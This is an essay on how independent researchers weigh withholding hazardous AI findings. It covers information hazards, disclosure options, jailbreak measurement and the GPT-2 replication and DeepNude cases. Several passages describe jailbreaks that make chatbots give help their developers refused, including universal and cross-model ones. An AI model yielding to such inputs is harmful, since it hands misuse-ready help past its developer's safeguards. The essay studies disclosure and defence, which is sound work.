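# How independent researchers decide whether to withhold hazardous AI findings

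## What release restraint is and why acting alone makes it hard

Release restraint is a researcher's voluntary choice to withhold, redact, delay or withdraw a finding, tool or model because publishing it might help someone do harm. Large artificial intelligence (AI) companies have staff to deal with this question, but the students, hobbyists, small firms and small research groups who also face it mostly do not. The known cases among these smaller actors begin in 2019, with a student who had made his own copy of a large language model, and run through 2026.

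Withholding findings goes against AI researchers' long habit of sharing papers, code and data freely. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, give two reasons for valuing this openness: it spreads the benefits of research widely, and it lets researchers build on one another's work. They also point out that few researchers publish everything. Many leave out the models, data or code that a reader would need to repeat the work, often for practical or commercial reasons. Withholding part of one's work is therefore common, though risk is an unusual reason for doing it.

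### Dual-use findings and information hazards

A dual-use finding is a result that can serve both protective and harmful ends. It may be a text prompt that gets a chatbot to do something its developer set it up to refuse. The developer can use the prompt to fix the weakness, but a criminal can use it to exploit it. The finding may also be a trained model or a finished tool, such as voice-cloning software, which can help to translate a recording or to impersonate a relative on the telephone. Or it may be an idea that makes AI more capable, such as a cheaper way to train a model. Such an idea does no harm by itself, but it speeds up the work of everyone who adopts it, whatever they are building.

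The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named the shared risk in *Information Hazards*, defining an information hazard (or infohazard) as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The restriction to true information matters because correction, the usual remedy for a falsehood, can't make a working recipe less dangerous. Bostrom distinguished several forms. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, since just knowing that fission could make a bomb may be enough to guide a capable physicist. An attention hazard arises when someone singles out already public material as especially potent.

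Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, adapted this scheme to machine learning and asked who gains in each case. Ready-to-use software, which they call a product hazard, helps people with little skill or only a weak motive. Models, code and training data help people who have some technical ability but no good researchers of their own. Attention to a technology helps people who had not realised it could serve them. On this scheme, a harmful prompt is close to a product hazard, because anyone who can paste text can use it. A new training idea is furthest from one, because only people who can train models can use it.

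Withholding a finding can draw attention to it, a risk known as an attention hazard. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A researcher who announces that a finding is too dangerous to share reveals that it exists and that it works. But saying nothing can delay defenses. Ovadya and Whittlestone observe that some public alarm about voice cloning may be necessary before telephone companies make it harder to fake a caller's number.

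### Jailbreaks and the numbers attached to them

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and a cross-model one also works on several developers' models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe rather than a chatbot's single toxic remark, because it repeatedly yields accurate harmful information through all the exchanges a harmful project would require. Finding universal jailbreaks doesn't require a large team. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

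Researchers usually express a jailbreak's strength as its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which it obtains the prohibited help. This rate depends heavily on how successes are counted. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers sent harmful requests several times with no jailbreak. The success rate was 100% when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, 50% when another AI model graded the answers, and 42% by their own informal reading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) identifies two further sources of error: some "harmful" test requests are harmless, and the automated judge makes mistakes that can favour one system over another.

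A success rate also needs a baseline. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, produced for the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain harmful requests and to 18.65% with known jailbreaks applied. The jailbreaks added about 7.6 percentage points, far less than the second figure alone would suggest. Someone who grades their own transcripts at home can easily misjudge how much they have found. Even with a sound success rate, it takes a chemist or a security engineer to judge whether the instructions in the answers would work.

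### From full publication to silence

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), placed approaches to disclosure on a spectrum between full publication and non-disclosure. Ovadya and Whittlestone divide the choice into what to release, when, and to whom. An invented case shows how much room that leaves. Suppose a library offers a chatbot that recommends detective novels and has instructions never to give away an ending. Ines, a reader with a laptop, finds a sentence that makes it reveal any ending she asks for. The same sentence works on the chatbots of two rival suppliers. (Bostrom's typology even has an entry for the harm: "spoiler hazard".)

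Ines could publish everything: the sentence, her transcripts and a script that runs the test. *Disclosure Choices*, from CERT/CC, the coordination centre for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out the case for doing so. Users learn the full extent of the problem and can demand action, and other researchers can confirm it. But publishing everything would also give pranksters the sentence on the same day.

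Ines could publish her results without the method, reporting that the three chatbots gave away the endings of 83 novels out of 100 but keeping the sentence to herself. The library would then know it has a problem, but nobody could check her figure. Maple and colleagues also withheld their prompts and code, but they kept the full evidence for authorised auditors, which Ines has no obvious way to do. With redaction, her article would explain the type of weakness she had found and black out only the exact wording. Suppliers would learn more from this, but a patient prankster might be able to rebuild the sentence from the description. According to CERT/CC, partial disclosure aims to slow attackers down long enough for a fix to arrive.

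Delay comes in several forms. Ines might set a publication date, review her decision every two months, or wait for some event, such as another reader publishing the same trick. She might also choose staged release, which means publishing progressively more capable versions while watching for misuse. She would first publish a sentence that spoils only short stories, then the full one if nothing bad happens.

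Delay does more good when somebody uses the time to repair the flaw. That is the purpose of coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the affected developers first and the public later, on an agreed timetable. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* reduces the process to asking repeatedly what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". The period of agreed silence is called an embargo. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describe it as an informal agreement with a definite end, lasting from a few days to a few months. Participants may leave it but must not extend it indefinitely. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), by contrast, is a contract that forbids a researcher to reveal specified information, and some developers' reward schemes for reported flaws require one. Under an embargo, Ines would write to all three suppliers, give them sixty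 days and then publish.

With managed access, she would give the sentence only to vetted applicants, perhaps a university group that studies chatbots. She would first have to find out who the applicants were. In 2019, according to Ovadya and Whittlestone, researchers often did this by "error-prone ad-hoc Googling".

Telling only the developer is simpler. The library's supplier may repair its chatbot, but readers never hear of the fault, and the two rivals stay exposed unless Ines writes to them too. Some findings have no developer to tell. CERT/CC once published a note on a weakness shared by all classifiers trained with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. It then had to ask whom to notify, since the people who devised the method could not repair other people's products. Open-weight models raise a similar problem because no central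 party can patch copies that people have already downloaded, and a capability idea has no flaw to patch.

Ines could also tell nobody and delete her notes. Her own copy would then never leak, but the chatbots would stay broken, and the next person to find the sentence might want to use it to ruin books. The standing objection to silence is this kind of independent rediscovery, in which someone finds the same thing without help from the person who withheld it.

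Finally, she could publish everything and take the page down if she regrets it. Withdrawal removes the easiest route to the material, but saved copies remain. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "access ratchet" to describe how access to a technology widens and generally does not narrow again. For the same reason, Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged their material by its worst realistic harm rather than the harm they expected in a typical case. Waiting keeps the option to publish later, which favours a pause when in doubt, unless the flaw is already hurting people who could protect themselves if they knew about it.

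How long a researcher should pause depends largely on whether restraint works at all, and people disagree about that. Sceptics argue that if the incentives are strong, somebody else will build or find the thing anyway. Others reply that even a temporary delay gives defenders time. Both can be right about different findings. Ines's silence protects almost nothing if any bored reader would have tried her sentence within a week, but if finding it took her a year and some luck, others may not find it for a good while. She can't easily tell which is true because she has seen only her own search.

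### What a laboratory or university can supply

Large organisations face the same uncertainty but have more help. Before Maple and colleagues published, MLCommons circulated its preliminary results and disclosure plan to its working group and outside experts. Child-safety specialists in Europe and North America reviewed the part on child sexual exploitation and said that results for each named system would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse. A member organisation then proposed that results this sensitive should appear only with margins of error. The benchmark could not yet supply these, so MLCommons followed both pieces of advice by holding back the detailed results and planning to release them later.

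OpenAI and Anthropic had even more resources in December 2026, when their unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the two companies would not publish their methods and would switch systems by mid-2027. Their joint statement also urged a faster move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026). A lone mathematician with the same results could have kept the methods secret just as well, but would have found it much harder to get anyone to replace the weak encryption.

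Independent researchers lack help, starting with reviewers and domain experts. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that individual researchers may lack the expertise to assess hazards, and they describe two problems that a second reader might notice. Two pieces of work that seem harmless can combine into something dangerous. Research can also advance in such small steps that no single one seems like the place to stop.

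Lawyers matter because merely testing a model for harmful answers can breach the developer's terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith, may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Contacts matter too. To get attention for a finding, Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to approach people they knew inside the companies, an option most researchers don't have. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *FLARE-AI* that AI researchers came to them several times with flaws affecting more than one developer, mainly to ask where to send them.

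An institution can also settle disagreements among its staff, because a director or committee decides and the rest have to comply. But if four friends each have a copy of a file and disagree about releasing it, the least worried one can post it alone. Philosophers call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, it happens too often.

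Institutional review also has faults. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a motive to play down jailbreaks that embarrass them, and Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that laboratories could cite misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. A researcher working alone has no employer's reputation to protect. Even well-established researchers cannot be sure that developers will accept their findings. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before launch. He and Barton-Cooper report that the developers listen but dispute how severe the findings are and set the timetable for fixes themselves.

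For the purposes of release restraint, a researcher is independent if that person or a small group decides whether to withhold a finding, rather than a large institution's review process. Researchers with an affiliation can still be independent. A doctoral student who makes the decision alone, for example, is independent until the university's lawyers take it over. Longpre and colleagues use the word in another common way, to mean evaluation by third parties outside the company that built the system. A large institute can be independent in their sense even if committees review its every release.

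### People who stay silent leave no record

Anyone who studies decisions about whether to withhold hazardous AI findings sees only some of them. CERT/CC notes a similar problem in software, where data on what happens when flaws are not disclosed are hard to get because those flaws are by definition hidden.

Researchers occasionally say that they are withholding findings without revealing what they found. Laborde's *The Responsible Disclosure Problem in AI Safety Research*, a post on a site for programmers, sorts two years of private jailbreaking experiments into three tiers. He could publish some results but found them uninteresting. For others, he could describe the type of failure but not the method. He kept the worst to himself, including answers that read like expert advice but could lead a vulnerable person towards self-harm. He once gave a talk about this inside a multinational company,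 so heavily redacted that by his account it barely made sense. He concluded that the responsible choice is to withhold such findings until a trusted intermediary exists. Outsiders can't tell from the post whether the hidden results were as bad as he thought, or whether a developer could have fixed the cause quickly.

Most people in his position presumably don't write a post. The known cases therefore over-represent researchers who announced their restraint, who explained it afterwards, or whose work came out anyway. Withholding may look more futile than it is, because a secret becomes a story only if it fails. The harm from withholding also goes unnoticed. If a researcher keeps quiet about a flaw and criminals later exploit it, nobody connects the two events. Nobody can tell from the known cases how often researchers hold back, or how often it helps when they do.

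## A student's copy of GPT-2 and a rival copy that was released (2019)

Connor Leahy left a fuller record of his decision to withhold a model than most people who make such a choice. In June 2019, while an undergraduate in Munich, he announced that he had copied GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI thought too risky to publish, and would release his copy online. A week later he explained why he had changed his mind. Two master's students at Brown University made their own copy that summer and released it.

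### OpenAI's staged release

GPT-2, the original model, predicts the next word of a text, so it can continue any opening a user types. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on eight million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding that version because it could imagine people using the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. In February, OpenAI released only a version with 124 million parameters (a figure it first gave as 117 million) and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

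OpenAI called this decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. It didn't expect secrecy to last. It knew that some researchers could already reproduce the work, and hoped to limit how many groups might publish a copy at first, while the field discussed what such systems could do. In May it adopted staged release as an explicit policy and released a version with 355 million parameters. It released one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

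*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that during the nine months OpenAI signed agreements with four research institutions to study the unreleased models. Cornell University, for example, tested whether readers believed the output, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained copies on extremist writing to see whether they would produce propaganda. Each extra partner also raised the chance of a leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, records a later leak, in 2022, of the trained parameters of the image generator Stable Diffusion, twelve days after its maker first let people use it through a hosted service.

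### Leahy's plan to publish

On 6 June 2019, between OpenAI's second and third releases, Leahy (2019) published two posts. The technical one, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, describes how he had trained a model of that size as a student with no funding. He had taught himself machine learning in his free time. Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme that lends computing power to researchers, gave him about a week on a cluster of chips that was, by his account, more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. He spent around 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money on the project. He had a side project at a Max Planck institute, but the decision about what to do with the model was his.

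He said he would release the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had already published the training code, instructions for building the dataset, samples of the large model's writing and two smaller models. One of the smaller models was slightly bigger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version, which, he noted, technically made it the largest GPT-2 model that the public could download. He later changed his mind only about releasing the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

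Leahy gave his reasons in a second essay of about 11,000 words. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, preserves long extracts from that essay and from its sequel, which has the same title as the post. Leahy argued that this particular technology might push people to deal better with the misinformation they already met online. He was wary of leaving the job to automatic detectors, because a person who relies on one is only trusting a machine's judgement instead of their own. He opened the essay by asking readers to prove him wrong, and gave them an email address.

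### The argument that changed his mind

OpenAI contacted Leahy almost at once, and he spent about an hour talking with three of its staff, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. He learned that the company had argued over the decision far more than its announcement suggested. Clark also told him about possible dangers of the model and about how governments and intelligence agencies work. An outsider could not easily have learned any of this alone. Leahy was grateful but still not convinced that he should hold the model back. He also read every comment and message he received, and thought that perhaps a majority of the writers fully supported him.

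A conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, changed Leahy's mind. The argument he took from it was mostly about future systems. Someone will eventually build a system that really is dangerous, and by then researchers will need shared habits for handling it. Incentives work against such habits, because careers and market share often go to whoever publishes first. If researchers who delay for safety are ridiculed or overridden, they will stop delaying, and competition will drive standards down. Leahy concluded that the field should respect a colleague's safety concern even if it later proves mistaken. On 13 June he announced that he would not release the model, though he stood by most of what he had written a week earlier.

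This argument applies whether or not the model could hurt anybody, which is convenient for a researcher who can't measure the danger. But it sets no obvious limit. Followed strictly, it would have everyone defer to any sincere warning for as long as the person who gave it stayed worried. In 2019 deferring was a modest sacrifice, because OpenAI had promised to discuss its strategy again after six months and was already publishing larger versions. A researcher asked to respect an open-ended refusal would have more reason to object.

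Readers on LessWrong also disagreed about Leahy's approach. One thought it would have been more cooperative to email OpenAI privately and wait a few days before going public, instead of opening with what looked like an ultimatum. The post's author replied that talking to OpenAI hadn't changed Leahy's mind, and that Shlegeris had confirmed he would not have spoken to Leahy without the public notice. The critic answered that nobody could have known this in advance, and that Leahy could still have posted after sending a private message. The critic is probably right that the email should have come first, since a few days of private talks would have done Leahy little harm. But an unknown student has few ways to find a good adviser, and Leahy found one through the announcement.

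### He announced the model before measuring it

Along with his change of mind, Leahy posted *Addendum*, a short note on the quality of his model. With OpenAI's help, he had compared the model properly with the original. The scores are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means, roughly, that the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The last column gives the best pre-GPT-2 results, which OpenAI had listed in February.

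| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | Best before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a long passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| PTB (Penn Treebank, mostly news text) | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

Leahy's copy scored worse than GPT-2 on all three tests, and worse than the older records. The gap was widest on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can follow a long passage. GPT-2 had caused alarm because its text stayed coherent over long passages. Leahy doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download since February.

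He had not known this when he announced it. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, with code as close to the published description as he could make it, and assumed that the result would match. His own tests didn't show otherwise because they were faulty. He had let training text mix with test text, which inflates a model's scores because it has already seen the answers, and he had used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand. The samples he posted came from a version about halfway through training. He wrote that he had got "cold feet" on realising what he might have, and had acted rashly.

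The mistake did harm in several ways. For a week, people debated the release of a dangerous model that did not exist. The LessWrong post admitted that its author had formed most of his or her views while believing that the copy was at full strength. Leahy had also said publicly that a student could match OpenAI with a few hundred euros and some borrowed chips. His own experience did not support this claim, which could only encourage others to try. He had also asked strangers to judge a risk without knowing the copy's true strength, the fact they most needed. A researcher can just as easily make the opposite error and release something powerful because a careless test made it look weak.

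Even an accurate test in May would not have settled whether to release the model. Leahy believed he had found the faults in his training setup and that they were easy to fix. He also thought somebody could start from his model and save much of the cost of training a better one. Those were reasons to keep withholding it, but his main reason was that releasing it would undercut what he had just said about norms. He agreed in a comment that the decision was mostly symbolic.

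### Why Gokaslan and Cohen released theirs

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen reached the opposite conclusion. In August 2019, just after OpenAI published its 774-million-parameter version, they put a 1.5-billion-parameter copy online for anyone to download. It scored about as well as the original on most tests. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues gave three reasons for the release in *OpenGPT-2*.

They argued first that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling had copied it using about $50,000 worth of computing time, which Google had again supplied. Many others could do the same, they reasoned, so withholding one more copy would protect nobody. They also argued that publishing a large model would give defenders a tool they lacked, because researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had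 built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and found that it was also very good at spotting fake news written by models like itself.

The first two reasons are weaker than they look. Leahy had more than enough hardware and still failed. Gokaslan and Cohen succeeded by adapting Grover's code and keeping most of its settings, so part of the hard work was already done. (Grover's makers had withheld their own largest models for safety reasons, but the code was enough.) Groups that copied the model also didn't necessarily publish it. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, written days before OpenGPT-2 appeared, reports that OpenAI had talked with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that no one had publicly released a full-sized version. Many people could have published one, but until then all of them had chosen not to. A single team's decision to publish was enough to end that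 restraint, which is how the unilateralist's curse works when a release is a mistake.

Access to the full model had some defensive value, but less than Gokaslan and Cohen claimed. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that a released model helps defenders, but pointed out that it also helps abusers and that no detector is perfect. Their own detector, built from a model that reads text but doesn't generate it, caught about 95% of the full GPT-2's output and did better than detectors built from GPT-2 models of equal capacity. OpenAI had also published a large collection of text by all four versions in May, so researchers could train detectors without having the largest model. But they couldn't retrain that model on new material, and Middlebury's tests suggested that retrained models are much harder to detect.

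The Brown students also say that they tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and got no answer. Leahy, who had announced a release date, got a call from OpenAI. Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI report that they, in turn, mostly couldn't find out how far other groups had got with their copies. It is unclear whether a conversation would have changed the Brown students' plans, since they had thought their position through and Leahy's talk with OpenAI had not been enough to change his mind.

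### The dispute over openness

The dispute over GPT-2 began months before either copy existed. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thought nobody had yet made a careful case for release, and tried to make one the day after OpenAI's announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that training such a model would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that including mistakes. A foreign government that wanted to swing an election could easily afford this, but a small organisation could not. He argued that withholding the model would therefore do least to stop the most dangerous users, while keeping it from people who might study it or build defences.

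Howard also saw benefits in a delay. He did not want the AI field to abandon coordinated disclosure, which is customary among software security researchers. He also guessed that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to catch up, which would give everyone else some time to prepare. He ended by saying "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model.

Hugh Zhang made a more confident objection in the online magazine The Gradient, in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He argued that only strict control of access protects people from a virus, because knowing about it doesn't make anyone immune, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do. Stalin could deceive people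 by erasing his enemies from photographs because few realised that photographs could be faked, whereas Photoshop has done society little harm because everyone has heard of it. Zhang concluded that OpenAI should make the model as widely known as possible. He added that open code lets researchers build on each other's work and check surprising claims.

Eric Zelikman (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that writing is not like photography. People use pictures mostly to support what they say, but they need words to say it, so they can't distrust all words. His main fear was astroturfing, in which a company or government fakes grassroots support by posting many comments. Readers who know this happens still can't tell which comments are fake. The remedies he could think of, such as ending anonymity or trusting only acquaintances, would each spoil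 something valuable about the internet.

Cornell's experiments gave Zelikman some support. Solaiman and colleagues report that readers who noticed errors in GPT-2's news stories often explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Readers' scepticism therefore looks like a weak safeguard, though a public with years of experience of such text might do better.

Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less about timing than the titles of their pieces suggest. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date. Zelikman expected a copy to appear within months whatever OpenAI did, and valued the wait mainly as a chance for researchers to work out their rules on a case with limited consequences before they faced a harder one. Leahy made much the same argument in June, but he had, or thought he had, the means to cut OpenAI's experiment short.

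The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that when a respected laboratory decides on its own against full release, it endangers the openness that language research depends on. EFF proposed giving the full model to academics. Both camps were arguing from precedent, since a cautious decision about a fairly harmless model could make the next laboratory more careful or give it an excuse for secrecy.

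### Whether restraint brings status

Many of OpenAI's critics did not believe its stated reasons for withholding GPT-2. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. Calling a model too dangerous to share also advertises how good it is, and outsiders can't check the claim. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI’s GPT-2*, answered that research would eventually cross the line into serious misuse, and asked whether the field should wait until then to decide what to do. That is a good reason for the policy, but it doesn't show OpenAI's motives.

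The suspicion persisted into 2026, when Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding security flaws. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accused several people who had worked on GPT-2 and were by then at Anthropic of repeating an old routine: "Scare, hype, release." The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* makes the same comparison but says there was better evidence of danger for Mythos, because it had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. Withholding GPT-2 may have been useful practice, but it also gave sceptics a reason to discount the next warning.

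A commenter on *The Hacker Learns to Trust* made a more personal version of the charge against Leahy. The commenter said that he had announced a historic achievement, discovered that it didn't work, and then done what best protected his pride by writing a principled essay about holding back. The commenter also suspected that Leahy took the arguments of respected people so seriously because they had treated him kindly. The same points made with insults on an anonymous message board might have led him to publish out of spite.

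The post's author accepted that status had played a part but not that it explained the outcome. Leahy had not changed his decision after an hour of friendly attention from OpenAI. He had promised to read everybody's objections, not just those of important people, and had seriously answered plenty of rude ones. Leahy wrote that learning that the model was weak had, if anything, tempted him to release it and apologise, since most of the danger had gone.

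Leahy also deserves credit for publishing the model's test scores and a list of his own mistakes. Withholding a model usually hides its faults, so someone who cared only about reputation could have kept quiet about the scores and let people go on believing the model was dangerous. OpenAI already knew the results, so they might have come out anyway, but Leahy published them without waiting to see. Outsiders can't determine his motives, and the case for or against releasing the model doesn't depend on them.

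He did not turn against open release in general. He later helped found EleutherAI, which Deep Dive: AI's *When hackers take on AI* describes as a grassroots collective working to open-source AI research, before starting the AI safety company Conjecture.

### The feared harms and the falling price

When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. According to Solaiman and colleagues, they saw people talk about misusing GPT-2 but found little sign that any of them had the skill to do it, and the talk had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to press coverage of the original announcement. If they are right, OpenAI's warning was an attention hazard, because the coverage it drew led people to discuss misusing the model.

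This monitoring could miss skilled criminals and intelligence services, who don't plan in public, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models. Still, OpenGPT-2 had by then been available for more than two months without a visible wave of abuse, possibly in part because such models still needed a good deal of human help to produce convincing text. Cornell's readers rated the credibility of the largest version of GPT-2 at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version before it, and OpenAI gave this small difference as one reason for releasing it.

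Jack Clark, who had talked to Leahy on OpenAI's behalf, looked back on the episode in a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Clark maintains that the harms people forecast from a good understanding of the technology do arrive eventually. But he thinks the forecasters have a poor record of predicting when the harms will come, how widespread they will be and how much damage they will do. Those details matter most in a decision about release. A nine-month delay helps if the danger falls within those months, or if somebody uses the time to build a lasting defence.

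Training such a model has since become much cheaper. Willison (2026) cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model that beat it on a combined score from 22 tests in about three hours, for about $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of roughly 600 in seven years, or about 2.5 each year. Withholding GPT-2 could therefore never have kept similar models out of people's hands for long. At that rate, though, the price would only have halved during the nine months OpenAI withheld the full model, to a little over $20,000, still far more than most students could pay. Gokaslan and Cohen didn't have to wait for a lower price, because Google lent them the computers and Grover's makers had already shared the code.

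## Invasive tools withdrawn or withheld by their makers: DeepNude and I-XRAY

OpenGPT-2 stayed online for months without a visible wave of abuse. DeepNude, a program that went on sale the same summer, did harm whenever it was used as intended, because it turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its maker withdrew it after tens of thousands of people had used it. Five years later, two Harvard students built I-XRAY, which let someone wearing smart glasses learn a stranger's name and home address by looking at them. The students demonstrated it publicly but did not release the code.

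### DeepNude's four days on sale

DeepNude's website opened on 23 June 2019. Its maker, an anonymous programmer who went by Alberto, offered a free version that put a large watermark over each picture and a $50 version that only stamped "FAKE" in a corner. Journalists at Motherboard, Vice's technology site, tried the app on dozens of photographs and reported in *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* that it needed no technical skill and that anyone could crop out the stamp.

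Alberto told Vice that he had started out of curiosity, then turned the program into a product because his earlier start-ups had failed and he needed money. He also said, unprompted, that he had asked himself whether it was right and whether it could hurt someone. Nothing he told Vice suggests that he asked anyone else. He reasoned that people could already do the same thing in Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials, and that the technology was within everyone's reach, so "if I don't do it, someone else will do it in a year".

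The Photoshop argument leaves out how much easier DeepNude made the job. A skilled editor needed several minutes per picture, according to Vice, while DeepNude took about 30 seconds and required no skill. It was a clear case of what Ovadya and Whittlestone call a product hazard, because it was usable by people who would never have learned to make the pictures in Photoshop. The second argument is the usual one about independent rediscovery, and events after the withdrawal partly test it.

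Motherboard's story appeared on Wednesday 26 June, and Alberto withdrew the program the next day. He said in a statement that he had expected a few sales a month and had never thought the app would go viral (Cole, 2019, *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*). He promised refunds and said there would be no further versions, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. He also asked people who had a copy not to share it, though their copies would keep working.

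The statement's main reason was that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high". Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who campaigns against image-based abuse, replied in AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) that this was not misuse, because the app was intended to indulge men's predatory fantasies. She was right, since the program did nothing else. Most findings that researchers struggle over have some protective use to weigh against the harm. DeepNude had almost none, so one conversation with a sensible friend before the launch might have been enough to stop it.

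The story that led to DeepNude's withdrawal also seems to have brought in most of its users. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report by the Amsterdam security company Deeptrace, cites DeepNude's own figures of 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users for June. Ajder and colleagues think most of this activity came in the 24 hours after the story appeared, when the traffic knocked the website offline. The coverage was a large attention hazard, though without it Alberto might have gone on selling the program quietly. Vice had illustrated the story with altered pictures of celebrities, with the nudity covered, but removed them after readers and academics pointed out that they could hurt the women shown.

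### Copies, a sale and a Telegram bot

The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) reports that by 2 July, hundreds of people were trading pirated copies of the $50 version. Some copies contained malware. Programmers had fixed bugs in others and removed the watermark. One group promoting the program on the chat service Discord had more than 20,000 members. Thalen's *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos* reports that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, banned copies of DeepNude, but they kept spreading elsewhere. According to MobyGeek's *GitHub Bans Copies Of DeepNude, The App Used To Undresses Women*, one of the banned copies came from DeepNude's own team, but MobyGeek is a minor outlet, so the claim needs better support.

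There is better evidence that the creators sold DeepNude. Ajder and colleagues report that the creators offered it for $30,000 on an online marketplace for businesses on 19 July, and that an anonymous buyer bought it. Three weeks earlier, the creators had written, "We don't want to make money this way." By September, two new websites were charging from $1 a photograph for what they called an improved DeepNude.

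The best-documented successor to DeepNude was a bot launched on the messaging service Telegram on 11 July 2019, two weeks after the withdrawal. It did not depend on the sale of DeepNude. It altered any photograph of a woman that a user sent so that she appeared naked. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020) concluded in *Automating Image Abuse*, a report from Sensity (formerly Deeptrace), that the bot probably ran on an open-source version of DeepNude. The original program ran on the user's own computer and worked best on a powerful one. The bot did the processing on outside servers, so users needed only a phone, and basic use was free.

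By the end of July 2020, users had publicly shared 104,852 of the resulting pictures in two Telegram channels, roughly triple the total three months earlier. Sensity's summary gives this figure as the number of women targeted, but it counts pictures, and the same woman may appear in several. The figure also excludes pictures that users kept or shared privately, so the true number of victims could well be higher. In a poll of the bot's users, 70% said they mainly targeted private individuals, and 16% named celebrities. A few of the shared pictures appeared to show minors.

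The bot doesn't prove Alberto's claim that somebody else would do it within a year, because whoever built it seems to have used his program. He may still have been right, because the research he built on had been public since 2017. The Register also mentions a Brazilian group that trained a similar model in 2018 for the opposite purpose, covering naked bodies with clothes. Other people could clearly have made an undressing app, but the first wave of abusers copied Alberto's.

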